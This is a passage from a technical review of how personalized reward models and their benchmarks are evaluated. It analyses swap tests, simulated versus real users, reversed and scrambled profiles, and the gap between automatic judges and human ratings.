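The standard errors are about 2 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.6 to 0.8 on PRISM, so the PRISM gains are more certain. Averaging scores from 16 profiles of the user and 8 profiles of similar users raised the 8B model to 75.92% on Chatbot Arena and 68.06% on PRISM.

One variation of P-GenRM comes close to a matched swap by scoring answers using only eight similar users' preferences. Its accuracy was 66.90% on Chatbot Arena and 57.65% on PRISM, compared with 73.61% and 65.79% when it used eight profiles of the actual user. Accuracy would not have dropped this much if the profiles were purely generic, so this is good evidence that they contain information about the user. However, like any swap, this comparison can overstate the personal gain, and on PRISM P-GenRM scored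 well below the population model when it used similar users' preferences.

A second result suggests that personalization helps. Zhang, Lin and colleagues grouped PRISM users into clusters with similar inferred preferences and weighted every cluster equally, regardless of size. The 70B population model then fell from 63.44% to 60.64%, while the 8B P-GenRM fell only from 65.32% to 65.21%. The population model apparently does worse on less common preferences.

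The comparison with the population model still doesn't isolate the effect of personalization, because P-GenRM learned from o3's reasoning and writes out an analysis before scoring, and the population model does neither. A version of P-GenRM trained the same way but without any user history would show how much of the gain comes from better judging in general. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 59.78% with one past choice, 64.62% with two, 72.68% with three and 72.50% with four, which is also odd because information about a person would normally accumulate more gradually.

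The printed profiles look generic. For one PRISM participant asking for music, the criteria are helpfulness (30 points out of 100), factuality (20), fluency (15), creativity (10), diversity of ideas (10), values (10) and safety (5). For the same person's question about moral responsibility, helpfulness, factuality and fluency together get 75 points, and the most specific criterion, openness to philosophical discussion, gets 15. Perhaps a small specific part is enough to change some predictions. Two profiles of one person are too few to tell, but they show that a method can beat a population model while writing profiles that would suit most people.

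### Simulated users and real ones

The table sets out how each study obtained its gain. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy, except for PReF's.

| Study and data | Who made the choices | Disagreement by construction | Population model trained on the same data? | Wrong-user swap? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, Attributes | GPT-4o as 84 users | Opposed traits in equal numbers | Yes | No | 10–15% in AUC |
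| Shenfeld and colleagues, PRISM profiles | GPT-4o as participants | Controversial prompts, one answer revised for a random user | Yes | No | 10–15% in AUC |
| Dong and colleagues, P-SOUPS | Simulated users | Opposed preferences, dissent on every pair | Yes | No | 37 |
| Dong and colleagues, PersonalLLM | Eight reward models | Dissent on 87% of pairs | Yes | No | 14 |
| Dong and colleagues, TL;DR | Five people | None imposed, dissent on 49% of pairs | Yes | No | 4 |
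| Lee and colleagues, PersonalLLM | Mixtures of ten reward models | Set by a diversity parameter | Yes | No | 1.9–4.9 |
| Lee and colleagues, TL;DR and PRISM | People | None imposed | Yes | No | 2.0 and 1.7 |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues, Chatbot Arena and PRISM | People | None imposed, but filtered for pairs that divide AI judges | Partly: P-GenRM also learned from o3 | No, but tested similar users' preferences | 2.1–5.5 |

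Simulated users make personalization easier because their tastes usually lie along a handful of dimensions that the researchers chose. In the PReF and P-SOUPS data, a language model also wrote the answers to differ along those dimensions. When Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the dimensions PReF had learned from Attributes, the labels included informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate, which are close to the ones they had put in.

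Simulated users are also more consistent than real people, which makes their choices easier to predict. Dong and colleagues treat their simulated users as perfectly consistent and doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9. If a person picks their true favourite with probability $c$ on every pair, they will give the same answer to a repeated pair with probability $c^2 + (1-c)^2$. If that happens 80% of the time, $c$ is about 0.89, and no model can predict more than 89% of the choices. On evenly split pairs, the largest possible personal gain is then 39 points, compared with 50 for perfectly consistent users.

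The simulated results still show that these methods can find personal tastes when the tastes are strong and the answers display them, much as Eldagla and colleagues' planted preferences did. They don't show how often real users have such tastes. The real-user rows suggest a gain that is small but probably not zero.

### When a user's own model chooses worse answers

*Test-Time Personalization* reports a case where more personal training made the results worse. A language model writes up to 30 candidate texts for a user, such as product reviews, and a reward model selects one. The selected text is scored with ROUGE, which measures how much its wording overlaps with what the user wrote. The experiments compare a global reward model, trained on everyone's data, with a separate reward model for each user.

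On product reviews from LongLaMP, a version of LaMP with longer texts, the users' own models selected worse candidates than the global model did. On LaMP-5, where the task is to write titles for a researcher's papers, the global model did no better than random selection.

The paper's diagnosis starts from a formula for the expected score of the best-looking candidate out of $N$:

$$U(N) \approx \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,c\sqrt{\ln N}.$$

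Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and spread of the candidates' true scores, $c$ is a constant, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true scores. A perfect selector has $\rho = 1$. If $\rho$ is zero, extra candidates don't help, and if it is negative, they hurt.

An average correlation can hide two kinds of failure. For some users the model gives nearly every candidate the same score, which the paper calls collapse and defines as a correlation below 0.1. On some prompts the correlation is negative, so the model prefers the worse candidates; the paper calls this reward hacking. If a share $\alpha$ of users collapse and a share $\beta$ of the remaining prompts are reversed, the effective correlation is

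$$\rho_{\text{eff}} = (1-\alpha)\big[(1-\beta)\bar\rho_{+} - \beta|\bar\rho_{-}|\big],$$

where $\bar\rho_{+}$ and $\bar\rho_{-}$ are the average correlations on normal and reversed prompts.

| Task and reward model | Users collapsed | Prompts reversed | Effective correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper titles, global | 17% | 46% | 0.04 |
| Paper titles, one per user | 7% | 37% | 0.09 |
| Paper titles, one per user with the fix | 0% | 22% | 0.31 |
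| Product reviews, global | 0% | 4% | 0.46 |
| Product reviews, one per user | 25% | 19% | 0.16 |
| Product reviews, one per user with the fix | 0% | 0% | 0.76 |

On product reviews, the users' own models had a slightly higher average correlation than the global model (0.43 against 0.40). They still selected worse texts, because a quarter of users had a model that barely distinguished between the candidates. This collapse was more common among users whose candidates all had similar true scores (30%, compared with 10% for the rest), since their data gave the model little to learn from.

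The proposed fix is to have each user's model predict a variance $\sigma^2$ as well as a score $\mu$, and to train it on the true score $y$ with the loss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

An error then changes the predicted score in proportion to $(y-\mu)/\sigma^2$. If the model assigns an example four times the variance, the same error has a quarter of the effect, so examples it predicts poorly have less influence on training. A second term in the loss sharpens the ranking among the best candidates. Selection uses only the predicted score, because adding the variance gave no improvement.

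Across five tasks, the fix reduced collapse from 15% of users to none and reversed prompts from 25% to 6%. The new models achieved 51% to 84% of the improvement that a perfect selector would make over random choice. However, the experiments don't include a global model trained with the same loss, so they can't show how much of this improvement comes from personalization.

The original failure also depended on which system generated the candidates. With two other ways of generating product reviews, the users' ordinary models had higher ROUGE scores than the global model (0.175 against 0.164, and 0.278 against 0.263). The fix also needs a long history for each user. The experiments used the 20 or 30 users with the most data for each task. When the models for news headlines had only a tenth of each user's history, selecting from 15 candidates scored 0.133, against about 0.128 for random choice.

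## Two good answers that differ only in one user's wishes

In most preference datasets, the answer a user picks is often also better by general standards, so a reward model can do well without knowing anything about the user. Ma and colleagues built Personalized RewardBench (a different benchmark from PersonalRewardBench, in the SynthesizeMe study) to prevent this. In every pair, one answer meets a particular user's criteria and the other doesn't, and both are supposed to be equally good otherwise. Even so, the best reward model picked the right answer 75.94% of the time without seeing anything about the user.

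### How the pairs are made

*LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) takes its questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where each post has a short title and a longer description. It uses the titles as questions and hides the descriptions. A language model read each description and extracted the points the asker wanted an answer to cover, usually about five. Annotators checked these points for 100 questions and rated them 4.9 out of 5 on average. The profile is the raw history of the asker's earlier posts, not a written summary.

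For Personalized RewardBench, a language model writes two answers of up to 100 words to each question. Both times it receives the question, the user's earlier posts and the list of criteria. The instructions for the chosen answer describe the criteria as what the user expects to see, while those for the rejected answer describe them as what the user does not expect and tell the model to avoid them.

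The result is 2,830 pairs, each for a different user: 767 on arts and entertainment, 989 on lifestyle and personal development, and 1,074 on society and culture. Human raters scored every answer against the criteria. On a scale from 0 to 1, the chosen answers averaged 0.97 and the rejected ones 0.12. The chosen answer scored higher in 2,827 pairs and tied in the other three. An AI judge given the same criteria agreed with the raters about which answer was better in 97.5% of pairs.

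These ratings confirm that the writing model followed its instructions, but not that the original askers would have preferred the chosen answers, because the askers never saw them. Raters also agree much more easily when they are all checking answers against a supplied list. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people rated how good personalized answers were. Scores from trained reward models and strong AI judges correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.3, and even trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another. The paper recommends that, ideally, the user concerned should do the judging.

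The criteria come from the hidden half of a single post, so they describe what the person needed to know that day. They are also personal in a narrower sense than a taste for short answers or informal language, because someone else in the same situation might well have listed the same points.

### Why models do well without a profile

Ma and colleagues say the scores are high because personal criteria overlap with general virtues such as practical advice. Their example is the first item in the society and culture set, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" Its criteria are communication with the supervisor, the effect of the supervisor's guidance on motivation, a comparison of the proposed methods, a possible middle ground, and the effect on productivity and data collection.

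The chosen answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a shift towards a newer discipline that interests the student. The rejected answer also draws on the student's history but doesn't mention talking to the supervisor. It recommends reshaping the project around the newer interests and warns that the final examination will be hard for someone who doubts the project's importance.

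According to Ma and colleagues, a general reward model can score the chosen answer higher because the criterion about communication matches ordinary professional etiquette. A simpler reason is that the student asked whether to tell the supervisor, and only the chosen answer addresses that question. Nearly every reader would prefer it, whatever their tastes. The method of construction makes such cases hard to avoid, because when a criterion is part of the question, an answer that avoids the criterion also fails to answer the question.

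A calculation like the one for PersonalRewardBench gives a rough idea of how common the overlap is. If the best model decided some pairs perfectly on general grounds and guessed on the rest, its 75.94% accuracy would mean that it decided about 52% of the pairs on general grounds. If it also made mistakes on those pairs, the share must be larger. So general merit probably separates the two answers in at least half of the benchmark's pairs.

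Ma and colleagues tested six reward models in detail. The weakest, InternLM2-1.8B, got 48.6% right on arts and entertainment, no better than guessing. The strongest, InternLM2-7B, got between 66.1% and 75.2% right across the three subjects.

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, scored between 97.78% and 99.09% when given the true criteria along with the user's history. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences that a general model can't recover. But the model that wrote the answers had used the same criteria, so the near-perfect score mainly shows that a reader who has the criteria can tell which answer followed them. The gap could also partly reflect general weaknesses in the reward models.

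Independent evidence suggests that better general judgment alone can raise scores on Personalized RewardBench by a large amount. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that reads a question and its candidate answers, then writes yes-or-no criteria aimed at the differences between them. A second model applies the criteria. The criteria writer scored 53.7% on the benchmark before training. After training on rankings of answers to ordinary questions, it scored 73.3%, or 75.5% when a larger model applied the criteria. It was never given a user profile. Ties count as errors, so part of the improvement may come from fewer ties.

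### Are the two answers equally good?

Ma and colleagues' own ratings of general quality don't quite support the claim that the answers are equal. In one of the three subject areas, the chosen answers averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. Both averages are high, so few of the rejected answers can be terrible. But the gap could arise if a third of them lost two points each for missing what the user had asked.

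The two answers could also differ in style, which would let a model recognise the rejected ones by their phrasing or length. Ma and colleagues made three checks:

- They measured how many words the answers shared. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two answers in a pair was about 0.4. The chosen answers shared 1.6 to 1.8 times as much wording with the criteria as the rejected ones did.
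- They trained simple classifiers to separate chosen from rejected answers by style alone. One used the frequencies of 150 common function words, such as "the" and "of", and the other used features such as length and punctuation. Their accuracy was between 61% and 65%.
- They had a language model paraphrase every answer. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points.

The paraphrasing test is the most convincing of the three checks, since it suggests that reward models respond mainly to the answers' content. The classifiers are less reassuring than Ma and colleagues suggest. Starting from the 50% expected by chance, a classifier without any information about the question or the user can still get a fair part of the way to the best reward model's score, although it had the advantage of training on pairs from the benchmark itself. None of the three checks tests whether the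 answers differ in helpfulness, and such a difference would survive any paraphrase.

The ranking is also harder to interpret because the model that wrote the pairs belongs to the same family as the one that ranked first. Related models may interpret a criterion in similar ways, or leave similar traces when told to avoid a subject, which could make the two answers in a pair easier for a model from that family to tell apart. A simple preference for its own family's prose wouldn't explain the result, because the same model wrote both answers in each pair. A second set of pairs written by an unrelated model would show whether the shared family affected the ranking.

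Ma and colleagues also argue that their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be in practice. They ranked six reward models by accuracy, then used each one to select the best of 16 answers and to train a small chatbot. The rankings had a correlation of 0.26 with the quality of the selected answers and 0.37 with that of the trained chatbots. Both correlations were higher than those for the two parts of PersonalRewardBench, but with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Quality was also measured by coverage of the same kind of criteria used to build the benchmark, which favours that benchmark.

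### Turning a history into criteria for the question

Adding the user's earlier posts to the prompt lowered reward models' accuracy on average. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch with training, since ordinary reward models never learned to score answers next to a long personal history. Most of that history also concerns other questions.

Accuracy recovered when a separate model, called a planner, first used the current question and the user's earlier posts to predict what this user would want the answer to cover. The reward model then received a short list of these criteria instead of the posts, and it was often more accurate than it had been without any profile.

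The planner comes from Salemi and Zamani, who used it to write answers instead of judging them. They trained it on thousands of questions whose true criteria were known. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how fully an answer covers the asker's criteria.

| What the answering model receives | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.327 | 0.416 | 0.468 |
| Question and a random user's posts | 0.281 | 0.347 | 0.374 |
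| Question and the asker's own posts | 0.400 | 0.428 | 0.471 |
| Question, the asker's own posts and the planner's criteria | 0.457 | 0.453 | 0.534 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the asker's raw posts added almost nothing to the score (0.471 against 0.468), while the planner's criteria added more than 0.06. Replacing the asker's posts with a stranger's lowered the same model's score by 0.097, but nearly all of that loss came from the harm done by irrelevant posts, so a wrong-user swap can mislead about how much the asker's own posts help. Salemi and Zamani report that the right profile improves scores by up to 62% over a mismatched one. That figure matches Gemma's increase from 0.281 to 0.457, which combines the effects of the right posts and the planner. Without the planner, the improvement is 42%.

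Some of the planner's benefit is probably generic too. After training on thousands of other people's criteria, it could predict many of an asker's criteria from the question alone, since almost anyone who asks whether to tell a supervisor something wants advice about the conversation. But answers improved as the planner received more of the asker's earlier posts, which suggests that the history also helps. Comparing this planner with one given only the question would separate the two effects.

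### Fine-tuned personal models

Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of reward model on Chatbot Arena choices and tested them on their benchmark, with and without a profile. One was a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, and the others were versions of SynthesizeMe, Group Preference Optimization, VPL (which infers a hidden code for each user) and PAL (which describes each user as a mixture of a few typical preferences). The table shows the published accuracies averaged over the three subjects.

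| Method | 3B model, without profile (%) | 3B model, with profile (%) | 8B model, without profile (%) | 8B model, with profile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.4 | 68.5 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 59.9 |
| Group Preference Optimization | 64.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 56.3 | 64.2 | 66.6 |
| PAL | 58.6 | 52.7 | 49.9 | 55.3 |

Profiles helped in six of the ten comparisons and hurt in four. The smaller Bradley–Terry model without a profile had the highest score. The results also seem fragile. In an earlier version of the paper, profiles raised that model's accuracy by 3 to 5 points in each subject, but in the revised version they lower it by 1 to 3. The label "without profile" is also inexact, because the Bradley–Terry model in that condition still received some context about the user and lacked only a written persona.

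These scores are weak evidence of how the methods would perform with the data they were designed for. Each user in the benchmark has one question and no recorded choices, so there is nothing to fit a personal model to. For this reason, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) does not run such methods on LaMP-QA, but Ma and colleagues adapted them. PAL, for example, normally learns a set of weights for each user from that user's choices. In their version, a small network estimates the weights from the user's five most recent posts.

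Even suitable data doesn't guarantee success. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* tested SynthesizeMe on Amazon, Yelp and Google reviews, where the same users appear repeatedly. SynthesizeMe had to select which of 64 candidate texts was closest to what the user had written. Its improvement over random choice was only 1–2% of what a perfect selector would have achieved, and a judge without the persona did no worse.

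### When the persona is supplied in full

A model that fails on a user's raw history may have trouble inferring what the user is like or applying that knowledge. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates these abilities by giving the model a complete description of the user. The benchmark has 8,298 pairs of answers for 200 invented personas, whose descriptions include occupation, personality and habits. Of these pairs, 4,457 answer questions written for a specific persona, and 3,841 answer general questions matched to one, such as how to stay healthy.

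Nine evaluators played the persona and chose the answer that was more helpful and suited that person better. In easy pairs, the alternative is a generic or ill-fitting answer. In medium and hard pairs, both answers are usually personalized to some degree, and the evaluators agreed less on the hard ones. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent for two chat models and three reward models.

| Model | Specific, easy | Specific, medium | Specific, hard | All specific | All general |
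|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (chat) | 90.6 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 77.2 | 83.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini (chat) | 87.3 | 73.4 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 81.4 |
| INF-ORM 70B (reward) | 85.2 | 75.9 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 82.3 |
| Skywork 8B (reward) | 74.7 | 72.2 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 78.3 |
| ArmoRM 8B (reward) | 54.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 57.9 | 72.9 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that reward models do well on general questions but struggle with personal ones. The overall averages only weakly support this, because chat models have much the same gap. GPT-4.1, a chat model, scores 6.0 points lower on specific questions than on general ones, and INF-ORM, a reward model, scores 6.2 points lower. The specific questions may be harder for both kinds of model.

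The easy specific pairs are better evidence. Each sets a personalized answer against a generic one, so a model trained to reward general quality is most likely to go wrong on them. The seven reward models scored between 54.2% and 85.2% on these pairs, while the ten chat models scored between 86.7% and 90.7%.

The answers in these pairs also differ in more than how well they fit the user's wishes. Tao and colleagues used another reward model to estimate how wordy each answer was, and in 84% of the easy specific pairs the chosen answer was the wordier one. Always picking the wordier answer would therefore do nearly as well as the best reward model. The prompt for producing worse answers also allowed the writing model to make them vaguer or less helpful instead of less personal.

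As with Personalized RewardBench, the form of the personal information mattered. Models did better with the full persona than with none, but passages retrieved from the persona's stored reading gave roughly the same accuracy as no information. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, a user from Northeast China asks what to eat after skiing. The retrieved passages cover a fat-loss diet and leave out where the user lives.

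Training on personalized answers helped mainly with the easy pairs. Tao and colleagues trained three small reward models on general helpfulness ratings, then trained new copies on the same ratings plus 10,000 pairs in which only the preferred answer was written with a persona. The extra pairs raised accuracy by 17 to 52 points on easy specific questions but by only 2 to 4 points on hard ones. A model can learn from such pairs to prefer answers that sound personal. This helps it choose a personalized answer over a generic one, but not decide which of two personalized answers suits the user.

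## True, empty, reversed and scrambled profiles

PersonaFeedback used personas of invented people, while UXBench Pro, a benchmark from October 2026, pairs profiles of real users with choices those users made. UXBench Pro also alters some of the profiles by removing their meaning, reversing every trait, or scrambling them so that they no longer fit the user. Each change tests a different explanation for why a profile changes a model's predictions.

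### Profiles built from account data

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from a large Chinese AI assistant whose users had agreed to share them. An earlier benchmark, *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), used a single trained judge to predict likes and dislikes for all users. *UXBench Pro* adds a user profile with seven parts: how often and how favourably the user rates answers, their age, the price of their phone, how heavily they use AI, their stage of life, the kind of place they live in, and their education. In one example, the user is a well-educated working-age adult in a major city who uses AI often, owns an expensive phone and tends to dislike answers.

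SynthesizeMe's personas came from a few choices between answers, but these profiles come from behaviour and demographics. They never mention preferences such as short answers, so a model has to guess them from the type of person. Such a profile can help only as far as people of the same type share preferences.

The test set, URM-Bench, has 800 pairs of answers. In some, the user saw two answers and picked one. In others, the user asked the assistant to try again, and Hong and colleagues assume that the later answer was better. This evidence is weaker, because people sometimes regenerate an answer and still prefer the original. The pairs fall into four groups of 200, based on why the chosen answer was better: it reflected the user's present state, addressed an underlying need that had to be inferred, suited the user's preferred style, or fit a long-term preference.

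### A gain concentrated in style

Hong and colleagues tested a reward model they had trained to compare two answers directly and 18 general chat models acting as judges, each with and without the profile. The reward model was the most accurate. The first three columns of numbers show its results, and the last column shows the accuracy of ten human annotators who never saw a profile.

| Why the chosen answer was better | Without profile (%) | With profile (%) | Gain (points) | Average gain, 19 systems (points) | Systems that improved | Annotators (%) |
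|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized the user's state | 86.5 | 86.5 | 0 | −0.7 | 6 | 87.0 |
| Inferred a need | 80.5 | 80.5 | 0 | −1.9 | 6 | 80.2 |
| Suited the user's style | 62.0 | 76.0 | 14.0 | 10.7 | 19 | 80.7 |
| Respected a long-term preference | 78.5 | 84.5 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 10 | 82.9 |
| All pairs | 76.9 | 81.9 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 18 | 82.7 |

The overall gain was 5 points, but the model gained 14 points on style and nothing on half of the benchmark. This is the same dilution as in the invented example at the start, but in real data. If only a tenth of the pairs had concerned style and the rest states and needs, the same model would have gained 1.4 points overall.

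Style was the only group in which all 19 systems improved. The improvement was statistically significant for 16, and for seven after correcting for the number of tests. On needs, the profile made two chat models significantly worse, one by 11.5 points.

The annotators, however, matched the user's choice on 80.7% of the style pairs without knowing anything about the user, which is better than the best model did with the profile. By the same calculation as for PersonalRewardBench, at most about 39% of the pairs can be evenly divided. General judgment should therefore be enough for most of the style pairs, and the models lacked some of that judgment. The chat models averaged only 53.6% on style without a profile and 64.1% with one.

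As with the weak judge in the invented example, a profile could supply some of the missing judgment without containing anything distinctive about the user. For instance, telling a judge that the user is an educated adult may push it towards what most of the assistant's users like. Measuring accuracy with other users' profiles would show how much of the 14 points comes from this effect, but Hong and colleagues do not report such a test on URM-Bench.

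*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to be careful with demographic profiles. The researchers trained language models to predict how individual annotators would rate texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but mainly for people with a unique combination of these traits, which let the models identify them. There was no real improvement for annotators who were absent from the training data. The seven parts of a UXBench Pro profile allow thousands of combinations, so they could identify people too. But the 18 chat models improved on style without any training on these users' choices, so identification can't be the main explanation for that improvement.

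### Empty and reversed profiles

The split into a shared part $r_{\text{pop}}$ and a personal part $d_u$ shows what each kind of profile should do in an ideal personal reward model:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{true profile:}\quad & r_{\text{pop}} + d_u \\
\text{empty profile:}\quad & r_{\text{pop}} \\
\text{scrambled profile:}\quad & r_{\text{pop}} + d_v \\
\text{reversed profile:}\quad & r_{\text{pop}} - d_u
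\end{aligned}
$$

Here $d_v$ is another user's taste. An empty profile should leave the population model's predictions unchanged, and a reversed profile should worsen them about as much as the true profile improves them.

The best reward model passed the first of these checks. A placebo of uninformative profile text changed its accuracy by 0.1 points, so the extra words alone don't explain the gain.

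Reversing all seven parts of the profile changed accuracy by 7.26 points overall and by 17.36 points on style. Reversing only the user's expertise changed accuracy on style by 10.96 points, while changing the user's location had almost no effect. So the model responds to the profile's content, and to some parts of it far more than others.

However, reversing the profile seems to do less harm than expected. If the 17.36 points are a loss from the 76.0% that the model scored with the true profile, it scored about 58.6% with the reversed one. That is only 3.4 points below its score with no profile, whereas the true profile raised the score by 14 points. The comparison is rough, since 17.36% is not a whole number of pairs out of 200 and the test probably used a subset. One explanation is that reversing a trait doesn't necessarily reverse a preference, because a student and a pensioner may both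 like short answers. Another is that part of the 14-point gain came from general guidance that even a reversed profile provides.

### Responding to a profile without using it correctly

A model can respond strongly to a profile and still misread it. Suppose that adding a profile turns $b$ of $n$ predictions from wrong to right and $c$ from right to wrong. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{b+c}{n}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{b-c}{n}.$$

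A model that associates expertise with a preference for long answers will change many predictions when given a profile that labels the user an expert. But if experts are evenly divided about length, $b$ and $c$ will be about equal and the gain will be about zero.

Even a large loss of accuracy from reversing profiles doesn't prove that the true profiles helped the model adapt to individual users. If most users are experts, a model could do well by treating everyone as an expert. Profiles that describe them all as novices would then lower its accuracy, even though the true profiles were no more useful than a fixed assumption. A stricter test has to check that the model does better when the stated trait matches the user, for novices as well as experts.

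Hong and colleagues only briefly describe their "congruence test" on technical proficiency, in which accuracy fell by 2.3 points on 258 pairs (p = 0.34). If they used McNemar's test, as they did for the other profile effects, these figures correspond to 11 predictions that became right and 17 that became wrong. The sensitivity would then be about 11%. A 95% interval would run from roughly −6 to +2 points, so a small benefit is still possible. They conclude that the model is sensitive to the profile's content but may not interpret every part of it correctly.

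Models that read past choices instead of profiles can have the opposite problem and respond too little to what they read. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that receive a user's earlier comparisons in the prompt. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those comparisons, so that the history described a user with the opposite tastes. On average, 85.95% of the initially correct predictions did not change.

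The models did use the history, which raised accuracy on one dataset's training pairs from 48.44% to 97.06%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models picked up shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before, and did not connect each label to its answer. Predictions about pairs on which everybody agrees should not change when the history is reversed, but accuracy near 50% without the history suggests that this dataset has few such pairs.

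Their remedy builds the direction of each choice into the calculation. Let $k_i^{+}$ and $k_i^{-}$ be the lists of numbers that represent the chosen and rejected answers in past choice $i$. The method adjusts a weight matrix inside the model:

$$W_u = W_0 + \eta\, v \sum_i \big(k_i^{+} - k_i^{-}\big)^{\top}.$$

$W_0$ holds the weights all users share, $v$ is a direction associated with high reward, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. A new answer moves further along $v$ if it resembles the answers the user chose, and moves back if it resembles those the user rejected. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the whole adjustment, as in $r_{\text{pop}} - d_u$. Wang and colleagues report accuracy up to 5.85 points higher than the best earlier methods.

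A stated trait can also affect unrelated predictions. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to play users who differed in only one trait, such as their appetite for risk. Changing a user's attitude to risk also changed which colour of phone case the model chose. Even when the models were told explicitly that the user had no preference about the unrelated choice, that choice still shifted noticeably in 37.7% to 76.3% of 477 test scenarios, depending on the model. Similarly, a judge that reads about a user's education could predict a taste in tone or formatting that the user doesn't have.

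In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, human annotators decided whether each fact about a user should affect the answer to a given prompt. About 20% of their decisions were yes, compared with 40–60% for language models. One small model generated an argument that a user's creativity should affect the answer to a factual question about music theory. After the model was trained on the human decisions, its output was that the answer should stay the same.

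### Evaluators that cannot see the user

The same problems arise when a model has to judge whether a chatbot's answers suit a particular user. Hong and colleagues had seven assistants answer 1,000 real requests, once with the user's profile and once without it. Their best reward model then compared the two answers. It preferred the answer written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it had no profile to read, and in 54.8% when it was given the user's true profile.

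A scrambled profile removed 57% of that shift. The total shift is 62.5 − 54.8 = 7.7 points, which divides into

$$0.57 \times 7.7 \approx 4.4 \text{ points from the match}, \qquad 0.43 \times 7.7 \approx 3.3 \text{ points from any profile text}.$$

With a scrambled profile, the evaluator would prefer the answer written without a profile about 59.2% of the time. More than two fifths of the apparent benefit of showing the evaluator a profile doesn't depend on it describing the right user. Some of the 3.3 points may reflect real information, because a scrambled profile can resemble the true one by chance when many users share traits. Matching swaps by topic addresses a similar problem with users' histories.

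The match explains 66% of the shift for expressive users, who give plenty of positive and negative feedback, but only 34% for silent users, who give almost none. About two thirds of the shift for silent users would therefore occur with the wrong profile. The evaluator preferred the answer written with the profile in 62.8% of comparisons for expressive users and 39.5% for silent ones. Silent users and those who give only occasional feedback make up 65.6% of the benchmark, so the average mostly reflects them.

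These percentages come from a reward model's judgments, and the users never saw the new answers. The groups may differ because silent users want less personalization, or only because the word "silent" gives the evaluator little information about what a person likes.

Length may also have affected the verdicts. Six of the seven assistants wrote shorter answers when they had a profile, and the more an assistant shortened its answers, the worse the evaluator judged them (a correlation of 0.96 across assistants). GPT-5.5, which did not shorten its answers, was the only assistant whose answers improved with a profile for every kind of user. Kirk and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the chatbot to which they gave a written description of the participant.

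Profiles were most useful at the start of a conversation. The evaluator preferred the answer written with a profile in 50.2% of cases when there was no earlier dialogue and in 39.6% after four or more turns. By then, the conversation may have contained much of what the profile could add.

An evaluator without information about the user can also mistake a personal tone for personalization. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a language model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about them. An AI judge that also had no information about the user rated these answers 8.89 out of 10 for personalization, compared with 1.90 for the model's ordinary answers. Giving the judge a randomly chosen profile to check against narrowed the difference to 5.48 against 4.87.

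Their benchmark cancels this bias by assigning tastes to simulated users at random. Each user has a vector $a_u$ of traits that show in their writing, such as enthusiasm. A random matrix $C$ converts the traits into tastes, so that enthusiastic users might prefer persuasive answers in one run and dislike them in the next. If $J_j(y)$ is the judge's rating of how strongly answer $y$ shows style $j$, the answer's score is

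$$r = \sum_j (C a_u)_j\, J_j(y).$$

The entries of $C$ average zero and are independent of everything else. For an answer $y_0$ written without information about the user, the expected score is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{E}[C_{ji}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[a_{u,i}\, J_j(y_0)\big] = 0,$$

however biased the judge is. A generic answer that sounds personal gains nothing on average, so a reliably positive score has to come from learning about the user. The best of the methods in the main comparison, which predicted a user's strongest taste from their earlier messages, beat ordinary answers 1.79 times for every loss. With the true taste supplied, the figure was 2.88. The random tastes make the test fair, but they also remove any natural link between how people write and what they like to read.

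### How well automatic scores match human ratings

Checking an evaluator against human ratings is the obvious safeguard, and evaluators have done poorly in such checks so far. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* reports a correlation of about 0.3 between automatic scores and human ratings, based on comparisons of personalized and generic answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no preference. Three annotators gave an average of 3.18 and rated 54.6% of the personalized answers as no better than the generic ones. Five AI judges all rated the personalized answers more favourably, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02, and their correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.11 to 0.38. The judge with the highest correlation, Llama 3.3 70B, also inflated its ratings the most.

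The annotators' own ratings had an average correlation of only 0.325 with one another, which sets a realistic standard for the judges. If a fourth annotator agreed with the other three to the same extent, their ratings would have an expected correlation with the three-person average of about

$$\frac{0.325}{\sqrt{(1 + 2 \times 0.325)/3}} \approx 0.44.$$

The best AI judge is a little below that, and the worst is far below it. The annotators were also rating answers meant for other people.

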